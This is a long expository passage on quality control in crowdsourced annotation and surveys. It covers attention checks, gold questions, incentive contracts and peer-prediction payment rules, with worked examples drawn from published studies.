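Workers can pass an attention check by reading and following it, or by luck, without reading the other items as carefully or answering them correctly. Attention seems to hold up reasonably well over the length of a survey. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) reports that an item's position made little difference to data quality in five surveys with 15,159 respondents in total. This may not hold for a day of labelling, which lasts much longer than a survey.

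### Whether people who fail give worse answers

Oppenheimer and colleagues tested this by repeating a well-known experiment on prices. Participants imagined sitting on a hot beach while a companion offered to fetch them a soda from either a run-down grocery store or a fancy resort, and named the most they would pay. They then answered the trick question, which 46% of the 213 participants failed. Those who passed would pay an average of $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's, which is the usual pattern. Among those who failed, the two prices did not differ significantly, and the variance of the answers was more than seven times as large. They also finished sooner, in 153 seconds on average compared with 191. Yet the two groups gave almost the same rating when asked how motivated they had been, so a requester can't identify inattentive participants by asking whether they tried.

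Lundmark and colleagues had far more data and found a weaker pattern. They pooled 66 rounds of data collection from online panels, with 194,433 respondents, of whom 40% failed a check. The average effect of the experimental treatments was 0.05 on the researchers' scale for all respondents, 0.06 for those who passed and 0.02 for those who failed. If those who failed had paid no attention, the effect for them should have been about zero, so many of them must have been reading at least some of the material.

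Excluding these participants did little for the results. The number of statistically significant treatment effects stayed at 57 out of 66, with two becoming significant and two ceasing to be. A rough calculation may explain this. Precision grows with the square root of the sample size, so an effect of 0.06 measured on 60% of the people is about as easy to distinguish from noise as an effect of 0.06 × √0.6 ≈ 0.046 measured on all of them, which is no better than the 0.05 the researchers started with. The calculation assumes that everyone's answers are equally noisy, which was not true in the soda experiment, where the exclusions helped.

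The difference in treatment effects between people who passed a check and those who failed also depended on the type of check. Effects were larger among those who passed by 0.08 for factual checks and by 0.04 for plain instructions, but there was no difference for trick questions. Factual checks have a built-in advantage, because someone who missed the key words of the scenario will probably fail the check and also show no effect. But if the treatment itself changes who passes these checks, comparing only those who passed gives a biased result. *Analyze the Attentive and Bypass Bias* proposes avoiding this by showing everyone the same short passage before the experiment starts and asking factual questions about it. In repeats of several experiments, people who did well on these questions showed stronger treatment effects, and the questions slightly outperformed rival measures of attention.

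### Building the check into the task

A requester can also make the checkable questions part of the work. In *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008) paid workers 5 cents to rate the quality of a Wikipedia article and describe how it could be improved. They got 210 ratings of 14 articles, and 48.6% of the comments were useless. Some workers wrote "None", offered only praise, or pasted the same sentence for every article. About 30% of the ratings took less than a minute, probably too little time to read the article. Eight of the 58 workers produced 73% of the ratings that the researchers flagged as suspect.

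In the new version, workers had to count the article's references, images and sections and summarise it in four to six keywords before rating it. Kittur and colleagues wanted faking a convincing answer to take as much effort as doing the work honestly. The share of useless answers fell to 2.5%, and the share of ratings that took under a minute fell to 6.5%. The correlation between workers' ratings and those of experienced Wikipedia administrators rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

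Some of this improvement is less impressive than it looks. The two shares of useless answers aren't quite comparable, because "none" can be an honest reply to a question about what an article needs but not to a request for keywords. With only 14 articles, chance could easily account for the higher correlation. The median time rose from 90 seconds to just over four minutes, but counting references takes time even if the worker doesn't think harder about the rating.

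Different people may also have done the new task. At the median pace, 5 cents a rating came to $2.00 an hour in the original task and 73 cents in the new one, so anyone looking for quick money had good reason to leave. The share of workers who rated eight or more articles fell from 16% to 5%. Kittur and colleagues also suggest that workers who see checkable questions expect someone to look at their answers, which could make the same people more careful. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because they didn't randomly assign workers to the two versions.

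### Why pass rates rise

Kittur and colleagues had the administrators' ratings for comparison. A requester who sees only that more workers are passing a check can't tell whether workers are paying more attention, workers have learned to recognise the check, or those who used to fail have gone elsewhere.

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 workers are careful and pass a check 95% of the time, while the other 400 are careless and pass 20% of the time. The overall pass rate is 65%. Any of three changes would raise it to 80%: half of the careless workers could become careful, 250 of the careless workers could leave, or the careless workers could learn what the check looks like and pass it 57.5% of the time without changing how they do anything else.

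| | Pass rate | Careful workers among those who pass | Workers remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 65% | 88% | 1,000 |
| Half the careless become careful | 80% | 95% | 1,000 |
| The careless recognise the check | 80% | 71% | 1,000 |
| 250 careless workers leave | 80% | 95% | 750 |

Once workers have learned the format of attention checks, more of them pass, but the group that passes does worse work. To tell whether this explains a rise in the pass rate, a requester needs another measure of quality and a count of the workers who left.

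Mechanical Turk workers became very good at these checks. *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects* (Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 90% of them routinely passed trick questions, compared with 54% of students in the soda experiment. In *Attentive Turkers* (2016), David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz compared workers with college students, and the workers passed more often in all three studies. The workers seem to have both recognised an old trick and read more carefully. Researchers had used the sports question widely, but workers also did better on newly written trick questions and responded more strongly than students to a tiny change in wording elsewhere. Selection may have contributed too, because the workers, unlike the students, depended on approval ratings to get more work.

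An attention check can change how people answer the questions that follow it. Hauser and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Hauser and Schwarz that used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. People did better on these puzzles when the attention check, a trick question, came just before them than when it came afterwards.

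Workers who have seen a trick question may become more attentive in general, or they may just conclude that this researcher sets traps. The 2016 experiments support the second explanation. Hauser and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers answer ordinary survey questions before or after a trick question. More attentive workers should have taken fewer shortcuts, such as choosing the first reasonable option on a list, but the order made no difference to how often they did. The surveys were large enough that they would probably have detected an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. A check could still help workers spot plausible errors in a chatbot's answers, since that task may be more like the widget puzzle than an opinion survey, but these experiments didn't test it.

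In *Can We Turn Shirkers into Workers?* (2016), Adam Berinsky, Michele Margolis and Michael Sances ran three studies of inducements, including warnings and training, meant to make inattentive respondents attentive. More respondents passed the attention checks, but their answers to the other questions were no less noisy, and some people dropped out. This is roughly what one would expect if people had learned to pass the checks without changing how they read the other questions. *The impact of attentiveness interventions on survey data* (2025) reports a similar result. Its interventions had some effect on attention but did not appear to change how strongly answers to different questions were correlated merely because they came from the same questionnaire.

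A second experiment by Oppenheimer and colleagues had more encouraging results. They put the trick question first and made the 50 of 144 people who failed it keep trying until they passed. Most passed on the second attempt. The 50 then gave the usual answers to the soda question, $3.23 at the resort and $2.13 at the store. However, everyone who failed had to retry, so they can only be compared with different people in the earlier experiment. The soda question also came soon after the correction, when people were probably still being careful. Annotation work goes on for hours, so the results from Berinsky and colleagues are probably a better guide to it.

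### Careful people who fail

Some people fail a check because they are trying hard. *Do instructional manipulation checks measure inattention or miscomprehension* describes an eye-tracking study in which all 21 respondents passed a short check and six failed a long one. Some of the six spent more time and effort on it than other respondents, so they had apparently misunderstood it. Others were probably rushing. The sample is tiny, but it shows that such misunderstandings can happen. An attentive person might also answer yes to an absurd question as a joke. Hauser and colleagues mention one that asks whether the respondent has ever had a fatal heart attack while watching television.

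Screening by other signs of carelessness has similar problems. Rettig and Blom (2024) examined one practice that is likely to misclassify fast readers as inattentive when used alone. *Checking the Checkers* (Gordon and Cozzolino, 2024), whose first author works for Prolific, found that every type of check was strongly related to some measure of attention, but that the type researchers use most was poor at separating attentive people from inattentive ones.

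To avoid rejecting careful workers, requesters usually use several short, plain checks and forgive one failure, as under Prolific's rules for all but the briefest studies. If a careful worker misses 5% of checks, a single check wrongly rejects one careful worker in 20. With two checks, and rejection only for missing both, the figure falls to one in 400. This protection weakens as the requester adds checks. If there are five checks and two misses still lead to rejection, 2.3% of careful workers would lose their pay. These figures assume that misses are independent, but a worker who struggles with the language of the instructions may miss every check for that reason.

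Requesters can avoid unfair rejections by paying for the data and discarding it, but this is expensive. At the 40% failure rate that Lundmark and colleagues found, a researcher who wanted 1,500 usable responses would have to pay for 2,500. Discarding data can also distort results if the people who fail differ in other ways from those who pass. *On the Statistical Analysis of Studies With Attention Checks* sets out the assumptions under which researchers can validly exclude participants who fail.

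Checks may also offend people. A question that appears to be about sports but is really a check breaks the ordinary expectation that someone asking a question wants to know the answer. Hauser and colleagues thought this might make people stop trusting the researcher's cues about what a question meant, but found no sign of it. Kung et al. (2018) found no evidence that common checks harmed the validity of a management questionnaire. Neither result is strong evidence about resentment. Hauser and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk workers were unlikely to show annoyance openly because their ratings were at stake. Berinsky and colleagues did see people quit.

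The time a check takes matters less, at least for a single check. In later studies by Oppenheimer and colleagues, people spent an average of 24.7 seconds on the trick question. At the $6 an hour that an honest worker earned in the example at the start, that time is worth about 4 cents. This is trivial in a half-hour survey, but a worker who is paid per item and meets a check in every short batch will notice it.

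### AI respondents

Sean Westwood's research showed that by late 2025 AI respondents could pass nearly all standard attention checks (summarised in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research*, 2025). Researchers can therefore no longer take a pass as proof that a person answered the survey.

Excluding respondents who fail attention checks can increase the share of responses that come from AI. Suppose that AI produces 100 of 1,000 responses and all 100 pass, while the other 900 come from people, who pass at the 60% rate that Lundmark and colleagues found. Excluding the failures removes 360 people and no AI responses, so the AI share rises from 10% to almost 16%.

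How many AI respondents there are is a separate question. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and treat several distinct risks as one. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* covers another analysis, which concluded that chatbots had not yet infiltrated the data. Both teams include Prolific staff and a former adviser to the company, which has an obvious interest in the answer. However, an outside researcher told Retraction Watch that the analysis it covered was rigorous. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes social networks where people share ways of getting into surveys for money. He found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who knew little English.

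Requesters still rely on attention checks. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era*. Of the 31 who had seen model-written answers in their data despite taking precautions, 19 had used attention checks. Some had also added hurdles such as disabling copy and paste. Velutharambath and colleagues think the value of such hurdles depends on whether workers find them more trouble than they are worth, and conclude that requesters can't yet reliably tell human free-text answers from model-assisted ones.

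Kittur and colleagues' redesign also worked by making a convincing fake rating take about as long as an honest one. In 2008 a worker had to open the article to count its sections and come up with keywords. A language model can now do both in seconds, so a requester using the same design today might get correct counts, sensible keywords and a rating from someone who never looked at the article.

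## How gold questions change effort, and where they fail

Workers who can't tell gold questions from ordinary items have to treat every item as if it might be checked, so a few gold questions can in principle maintain effort on thousands of other items. How well this works in practice depends a lot on which items the requester picks as gold questions and what workers learn from their scores.

### Making, mixing and scoring gold

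Most gold questions are items that someone trustworthy has already answered. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, used search results that an online retailer's experts had already judged. Experts are expensive, so requesters also choose gold questions from items that workers have already labelled. Google's patent filing *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units* describes choosing these items based on the workers' answers and accuracy, and dropping gold questions that become old or prove too subjective.

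The requester then mixes the gold in with the ordinary items. In Le and colleagues' study, workers had to complete 20 training items and then saw five gold items for every 20 ordinary ones, so a fifth of their later work produced no new labels. Some requesters need much less gold. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, by Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, mentions a rule of thumb for estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price, that sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. Someone who labels 400 items would get 20 gold questions, and someone who labels 10,000 would get 100.

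With hidden gold, workers never learn which items were gold or how they did on them. The requester may use the scores to pay or remove people, as Appen does, or just to decide how much to trust each person's answers. Le and colleagues cite an experiment on movie ratings in which weighting workers by their error rates on gold raised accuracy from 95% to 99.8%, a kind of improvement that doesn't require anyone to work harder.

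With visible gold, workers see the correct answer and their score just after they submit the item. They can learn from their mistakes and object if the requester's answer is wrong. But visible gold is easier to use up, because a worker who has seen the answer will know it next time.

Hidden gold questions also become less reliable with repeated use. Ordinary items usually come up once per worker, but items from a small gold set keep coming back. If one item in five is gold, a worker who labels 1,000 ordinary items also labels 250 gold ones. With only 50 items in the gold set, each appears about five times, and the worker may start to recognise them without trying. The score then partly measures memory, and a careless worker after weeks on the job can score better than a careful newcomer.

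Oleson and colleagues (2011), in *Programmatic Gold*, proposed generating gold questions in bulk to avoid this. Staff look through finished work for common mistakes, and software then creates new items that test for them. For example, it could change a digit in a business listing's correct phone number, so that the right answer becomes "wrong number". The requester gets more gold questions and can aim the feedback at errors that people actually make. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, found that workers can also defeat small gold sets by colluding.

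### What workers learn from the mix of answers

Workers can also learn the wrong lesson from visible gold questions. Le and colleagues tested this at CrowdFlower, where workers judged whether product search results matched what the shopper was probably looking for. For the search "iphone", a phone was "matching" and a phone case was "not matching". The other two labels were "off topic" and "spam".

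In the batch that needed labels, 83% of the results were "not matching". The researchers randomly assigned 255 workers to five versions of the task that differed only in their gold questions, and 116 workers passed the training. "Not matching" was the right answer to 8% of the gold questions in the first version and 84% in the last.

Workers picked up the pattern. Their average accuracy on the real items rose from 69% in the first version to 79% in the last, with the others in between. But a worker who answered "not matching" every time would have scored 83%, better than the average in any version, so the rise is a weaker argument for gold that resembles the real data than it seems.

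The requester wanted the combined judgment of five workers, and a more even mix of gold questions made that judgment more accurate. When 47% of the gold was "not matching" and 45% "matching", the majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 85% for the gold that resembled the real data. Individual workers averaged 75% accuracy with the even mix and 79% with the skewed one. If every worker had the average accuracy and errors were independent, a rough calculation puts the majority vote at 90% for the even mix and 93% for the skewed one. The even mix came close to this estimate, while the skewed mix fell well short, presumably because workers who had learned to expect "not matching" overlooked the same exceptions, and a majority vote can't correct errors that most of the workers make.

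Only 25 workers passed the training in the even version and 17 in the most skewed one, so some of the difference may be luck. Whatever the experiment shows, a skewed mix is also worse at catching workers who give the same answer every time. They would score 84% on the most skewed gold questions but only 47% on the even mix.

Similarly, if the longer chatbot answer is the correct choice in most of the visible gold questions, annotators will probably start to favour length when they are unsure. Le and colleagues found that even honest workers form expectations about the data and apply them to later questions.

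### When some items take more work

Flat pay creates particularly bad incentives when some items take much longer than others. Hettiachchi and colleagues, working at Amazon, studied this by asking Mechanical Turk workers to draw a box around every face in a set of 140 photographs, which had between 1 and 14 faces each. In the standard version, a photograph with up to seven faces paid 16 cents and one with more paid 44 cents. Workers therefore earned 16 cents a box when a photograph had one face, but only about 2 cents a box when it had seven.

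The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two covered. A perfect box scored 100% and a missed face scored zero. Scores fell as the number of faces in a photograph rose, partly because workers missed more of them. Workers also spent less time on each box. One would expect this if people stop when they feel they have done enough for the money. However, small faces were harder to box accurately, and crowded photographs probably contain more of them.

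Hettiachchi and colleagues then tried several standard remedies:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard pay | 73.7% |
| 4 cents for each face in the photograph | 69.1% |
| Small base payment, then a bonus for each face boxed correctly | 59.5% |
| Small jobs of up to three faces, which other workers had marked | 71.7% |
| Small jobs of up to three faces, marked from the answer key | 67.5% |
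| Workers taking turns to add up to three boxes | 55.6% |
| Visible gold | 75.5% |

Only visible gold beat the standard version. Paying for each face didn't help because the payment depended on how many faces the photograph contained, so workers still had nothing to gain by finding the last one. The bonus did reward workers for finding faces, but Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that people were unwilling to put in the work for a tiny guaranteed payment and the promise of a bonus. The bonuses in the section on pay worked better, perhaps because they came on top of a worthwhile base payment.

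In the visible-gold version, one photograph in five was gold. After submitting a gold photograph, workers saw which faces they had missed and how accurate each box was. The researchers warned in the instructions that poor scores would keep workers out of future tasks, but they didn't remove anyone during this version.

The gain of 1.8 percentage points is small and less certain than it looks, because the significance tests treat each submitted photograph as separate evidence. Only 24 people did the standard version, and one person's work tends to be similar across photographs. Workers with visible gold also spent less time on each photograph, at 168 seconds compared with 183, so they don't seem to have improved by slowing down. They may have learned to draw better boxes. Many also left after a few photographs. Hettiachchi and colleagues welcome this as a sign that the checks put off careless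 people, but the scores may equally have discouraged careful ones.

The timing of the gold questions gives better evidence about effort. Quality held steady when gold questions kept appearing, but when they all came at the start, it declined as workers did more photographs, just as it did without any gold questions. Workers are unlikely to have forgotten how to draw a box, so continued testing probably helped sustain their effort, although people who stay for a long job may differ from those who leave.

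Continued testing needn't be very frequent. One schedule used gold for the 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 8th and 13th photographs, and so on, then for one in every 20 after the first 50. It used about 11 gold photographs in the first 100 instead of 20, and the average score was slightly higher, at 75.7%.

Adding a bonus for high gold scores did no better than the warning. The best version combined bonuses with removal. Workers saw a banner with their running score and the tier it put them in. Anyone who failed a gold photograph got another one immediately, and three failures in a row led to removal if the worker's average was also too low. The average score rose to 79.3%, mostly because of better work on crowded photographs, and workers still spent only 168 seconds on each. The study can't show which change was responsible, because removing the worst workers raises the average even if nobody else works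 differently.

### Why effort drifts toward the pass mark

The banner could also have reduced some workers' effort, since a worker who sees that they are well above the bonus threshold may decide to relax. Liu and colleagues, whose model of annotation appeared in the opening section, analysed a general form of this problem.

The contract pays a base amount plus a bonus. The company estimates the annotator's hidden commitment level, θ, as the value that makes the annotator's answers to n gold questions most probable. The annotator gets the bonus if this estimate reaches a pass mark announced in advance.

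The estimate's typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of gold questions, so the company needs four times as many questions to halve it. Because the estimate is noisy, an annotator whose true commitment is exactly at the pass mark will fail about half the time, and so has a reason to aim higher.

How far above the pass mark an annotator aims depends on how much a little more effort would improve the chance of getting the bonus. It helps a lot near the mark but makes almost no difference well above it, where the annotator would pass anyway. The annotator adds effort until the expected gain is no longer worth the extra work. When there are few gold questions, this leaves a wide safety margin. As the test becomes more precise, a narrower margin gives good protection, so the annotator can put in less effort.

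Suppose the bonus is $10 and the pass mark is a commitment of 0.70. Each extra 0.01 of commitment takes effort that the annotator values at 8 cents, and the estimate's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.6/√n. The table compares an annotator who chooses the most profitable commitment with one who stays at 0.82 regardless of the test.

| Gold questions | Most profitable commitment | Chance of failing | Chance of failing at 0.82 |
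|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 2.0% | about 2% |
| 400 | 0.77 | 0.9% | about 0.003% |
| 1,600 | 0.74 | 0.4% | practically zero |

The last column shows that the chance of a wrong result usually shrinks exponentially as a test gets longer, if the person taking it doesn't change their effort. But an annotator with practically no chance of failing is working harder than the bonus requires. They can relax a little and lose almost nothing, and will keep doing so until the risk to the bonus outweighs the effort saved. Some risk of failure therefore remains however long the test is, and it shrinks much more slowly than it would if their effort stayed the same.

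Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the test result falls at the rate 1/√(n log n). To sketch the argument for normally distributed errors, let x be the annotator's margin above the pass mark divided by the typical error of the estimate, σ/√n. The gain from a little more effort is the bonus times √n/σ times φ(x), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The annotator stops adding effort when this gain equals the burden of the extra effort, which doesn't depend on n. So φ(x) must fall in proportion to 1/√n, and x must grow like √(log n). The chance of failing is the area under the tail of the bell curve, which is roughly φ(x)/x when x is large. Dividing 1/√n by √(log n) gives 1/√(n log n). When failures are rare, the variance of a pass-or-fail result is almost the same as the chance of failing, so it falls at this rate too.

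The company can correct for the drift by raising the pass mark. In the example, with 400 gold questions, it can get a commitment of 0.82 by setting the mark at 0.75. But 0.9% of annotators who do exactly what it wants would still lose the bonus through bad luck, and the company has to pay annotators who dislike risk extra to accept this chance.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from largely the same team, suggests a way to reduce this loss. It compares the single bonus with pay that rises in proportion to the score. Under proportional pay, each additional mistake lowers pay by the same amount whatever the annotator's score, so annotators have no particular score to aim for. The company's loss from being unable to see effort then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the fastest rate any contract can achieve under the paper's assumptions. However, the later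 paper notes that proportional pay gives the company less control over how much effort annotators choose.

This assumes that annotators know the pass mark and can fine-tune their effort, but they may have only a vague idea of the mark or of how to adjust to it. Keeping the pass mark vague might make them aim higher, as a vague bonus target did in Ho and colleagues' proofreading experiment. Hettiachchi and colleagues instead used their banner to make the target clear, and still got better work on average. They didn't report whether workers in the highest tier reduced their effort.

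### Choosing gold for preference labels

Liu and colleagues' theory assumes that an annotator's answers to gold questions are a fair sample of their work. The correct answer to a gold question should therefore be certain, because a careful annotator and a random one look much the same on an item that divides careful people evenly. Gold questions should also look like the other items, because annotators who can spot them can neglect the rest.

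For preference labels, they propose using an existing reward model to find such items. The requester picks the pairs with the model's most confident predictions of which response people will prefer, and can ask experts to remove bad ones. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's predictions matched the recorded labels for more than 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth. They suggest using a few tens to a hundred gold questions.

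They then compared such gold questions with attention checks in an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific. Each annotator saw nine pairs of chatbot responses and judged which response in each pair was safer. Two of the pairs were tests. For half of the annotators, the tests were gold questions that looked like ordinary pairs. For the other half, the same two pairs were attention checks, with an added sentence that told them which response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both tests right.

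The researchers measured accuracy on the other seven pairs. With real gold, annotators who passed both tests were right 92.2% of the time and the rest 81.1%, a gap of 11 percentage points. With instructed checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%, a gap of 7 points.

This result is expected because judging two pairs well is more like judging seven others than following an instruction is. But the experiment is too small to establish it. Each annotator's accuracy is based on only seven answers. The observed difference between the two gaps is 4 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 5 points even if each group had split evenly into passes and failures.

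A larger experiment of the same kind would still show only that gold is better at sorting annotators, which it could do without making anyone more careful. Testing whether gold improves the work would mean comparing the average accuracy of everyone who had real gold with that of everyone who had instructed checks or no checks. The Prolific experiment had no group without checks, and the published comparison is between people who passed and people who failed. Sorting is still useful to a requester, who can keep the better annotators or give their labels more weight.

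### Easy gold and close calls

The seven ordinary pairs in that experiment also had fairly clear answers, which the researchers needed to measure accuracy. Real preference data contains many close calls, and for these the two criteria conflict. A pair whose answer is certain enough to be gold is easy, so it differs from the pairs that careful people disagree about, even if it has the same layout.

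An annotator can therefore judge the easy pairs properly, guess on the close ones and still pass the gold checks, without knowing which items are gold. Per-item pay makes this tempting, since close pairs tend to take the longest to judge. A tired annotator can also do it without planning to cheat, by giving up whenever the answer isn't obvious. The model described above doesn't cover this behavior because commitment in it is the same on every item. Errors on close pairs may do the most harm in training, as a later section explains.

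Having an expert check the close calls does little to distinguish careful annotators from guessers. Suppose 60% of careful people would prefer response A and 40% response B. A careful annotator will then agree with a careful expert 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while a guesser will agree 50% of the time. The requester would need to check about 6,800 such pairs to tell the two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error either way. About 270 would be enough if the requester knew which response most careful people preferred in each pair, but finding that out would mean paying many people to judge each one.

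Real datasets mix easy and close pairs, which makes the problem less extreme. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculated how many items an ideal inspector would have to check to tell a fully committed annotator from one who guesses on 10% or 20% of items. On three of four datasets, the inspector needed 100 to 500 items to reduce the risk of error to a reasonable level. The fourth had clearer preferences and required far fewer. If each annotator labels 1,000 items a week, a company that assesses them weekly would have to pay experts to redo much of the work.

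The same paper proposes giving annotators some items twice and checking whether they choose the same response each time. This allows for honest differences of opinion, because the requester compares annotators only with themselves. If an annotator is fully committed with probability η, and a committed annotator contradicts their earlier answer with probability δ/2, then the chance that the two answers match is

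1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

With δ = 0.1, a fully committed annotator matches 95% of the time and a guesser 50%. Seven repeated pairs would be enough to separate them fairly well. If the requester asks for at least six matches, the committed annotator fails about 4% of the time and the guesser passes about 6%. The repeats can include close calls, where gold questions are no use, and they don't require an expert.

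The calculation depends on committed annotators having stable opinions about close pairs. If someone can't decide between two responses, they may well choose differently the second time, and the check would penalise them for an honest answer. Liu and colleagues support the method by comparing error bounds under assumed values of δ. They didn't ask annotators to label the same pairs twice, so the paper can't show how often careful annotators change their answers on close pairs.

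Annotators may also recognise a pair and repeat their earlier answer. A longer delay makes this less likely, and swapping the order of the responses would catch someone who always clicks on the first. But an annotator who always picks the longer response will give consistent answers without reading either one.

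## Paying workers for agreeing with one another

Requesters who can't use gold questions can instead pay workers when their answers match. But workers can give matching answers without reporting what they think of the item.

### Betting on the majority

The simplest agreement bonus rewards workers for giving the most common answer. Suppose a worker comparing two chatbot responses prefers B but expects 70% of the others to choose A. If the bonus depends on matching one other worker picked at random, the worker has a 70% chance of earning it by reporting A and a 30% chance by reporting B. If it depends on matching the majority of five others who choose independently, the chances are 84% and 16%. A worker who wants the bonus therefore reports A, even after reading both responses carefully. If everyone reasons this way, they all report A, and the requester can't see that 30% of them preferred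 B.

Workers also produce high agreement when they copy from each other or take answers from a second account or a chatbot. If a requester pays five workers and four of them copy the fifth, who is right 80% of the time, the majority vote is also right 80% of the time. It would be right 94% of the time if all five had the same ability and worked independently.

Workers can also agree without communicating if they settle on the same easy rule. Suppose 5% of a batch of comments are toxic and honest workers judge each comment correctly 90% of the time. Two honest workers will agree on 82% of the comments. A worker who answers "not toxic" every time, without reading anything, will agree with an honest one on 86%.

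These three behaviours look much alike in the data, but some are easier to catch than others. Wholesale copying is the easiest, because two independent workers who are each right 80% of the time on two-choice items have only about one chance in 2,200 of agreeing on 20 in a row. Copiers who change a few answers are harder to spot. Following an easy rule such as "pick the longer response" produces a correlation with length, but honest workers may prefer longer responses too. Nobody can tell from a single label that a worker guessed the majority answer, because a worker who really prefers that answer would give the same label.

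The harm from paying for agreement depends on what the requester wants to know. Workers checking whether a phone number matches the one on a company's website are all looking at the same page, so their best guess about other people's answers is usually the right answer. When workers judge whether a joke is offensive, their disagreement may be what the requester needs to learn about. Coyne argues that agreement is a suitable check when annotators supply evidence about facts or stand in for the developer's own judgment, but not when they are meant to represent the range of views in a population.

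Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tested many financial and social incentives on Mechanical Turk in 2011, including rewards and penalties tied to other workers' answers. They used a content analysis task on which they could measure accuracy. Workers did better when they had money at stake and had to think about how their peers would respond. Most of the other incentives had weak effects. Since the questions had right answers, trying to predict what careful peers would say probably made workers look harder for those answers. The study offers little evidence about questions of taste, where the same incentive would encourage people to hide an unusual opinion.

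One of those incentives used a description of a scoring rule from *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004). The rule is designed to protect unusual opinions. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how common every answer will be. The rule rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% choose B over A but the group predicted 20%, then B scores log(0.30/0.20) = 0.41 and A scores log(0.70/0.80) = −0.13. People who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do, so someone who prefers B will expect the group to underestimate how common B is, and will expect to gain by answering B.

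### Peer prediction and the candy experiment

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed the original peer-prediction rule in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Workers report only their answer. The requester turns each answer into a forecast of another worker's answer and pays the worker according to how accurate the forecast is.

In the earlier example, suppose that people who prefer B expect 70% of the others to choose A, while people who prefer A expect 80%. The requester has to know these figures. A report of B then counts as a 70% forecast that the other worker says A, and a report of A counts as an 80% forecast. One suitable score is 1 − (1 − p)², where p is the probability that the forecast gave to the other worker's actual answer. A worker who prefers B can expect:

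- Reporting B: 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79
- Reporting A: 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.78

Honesty now pays slightly better, even though most people disagree with this worker. The difference is small, but the requester can scale up the payments until it is large enough to matter. However, the calculation assumes that the other workers are honest. If everyone reports A whatever they think, the forecast is always right and everyone scores 0.96, which is more than honest workers get whichever answer they prefer.

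*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people would find such a solution. Workers on Mechanical Turk played children who go trick-or-treating together. Each secretly received an M&M or a gummy bear from the same house and then told a clown which one it was. The instructions made clear that players could claim either candy. Some houses gave out M&Ms 20% of the time and others 70%, so a player who got an M&M had reason to think the others had too. Groups of three or four played 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of the others' claims after each one. Players earned $1 plus their average reward per round.

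| Payment rule | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all give one answer | Games that settled on fixed answers | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching another player pays, most of all on M&Ms | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | about 46%, on M&Ms | 5% |
| Matching pays the same on either candy | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Matching exactly two of three others pays most | $0.90 | $0.80 | under 5%, split three to one | none |
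| Unanimity pays very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2%, on M&Ms | none |

The last two rules stopped most groups from settling on fixed answers, but they didn't make the players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players answered almost at random, perhaps because the payment table was hard to understand. In a fifth version, 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents a round. Two-thirds of them told the truth throughout, compared with 15% to 20% under the peer-prediction rules for which Gao and colleagues give a figure.

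The comparison with flat pay is not quite fair to peer prediction. People on flat pay had nothing to gain by lying and no other players to watch. Annotators also don't usually spend 20 rounds with the same few people and see their answers. More importantly, telling the truth in the candy game took no effort, while an honest label may take several minutes, so the experiment couldn't show whether peer prediction makes people work harder. Gao and colleagues conclude only that these rules may do harm when being honest is about as easy as being strategic.

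Other experiments had more favourable results. Gao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the researchers used Prelec's rule. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports that a related bonus, the peer truth serum, corrected workers' shared biases and raised accuracy by up to 80%. Workers in that experiment could choose from many answers, which makes it harder to settle on the same one without communicating.

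### Subtracting agreement that means nothing

On a single question, two people who both looked carefully and two people who always say A can produce exactly the same pair of answers. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, use several questions to tell them apart. The requester checks how often two workers agree on the same question, then subtracts how often one worker's answer to one question matches the other's answer to a different question:

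score = P(agree on the same question) − P(agree on different questions)

Workers who always give the same answer match other workers as often on different questions as on the same question, so they score zero. In the toxic comment example, the worker who always says "not toxic" matches an honest worker 86% of the time in both comparisons. Two honest workers match 82% of the time on the same comment and 76% of the time on different comments, so they score 0.06 and now earn more than the worker who always says "not toxic."

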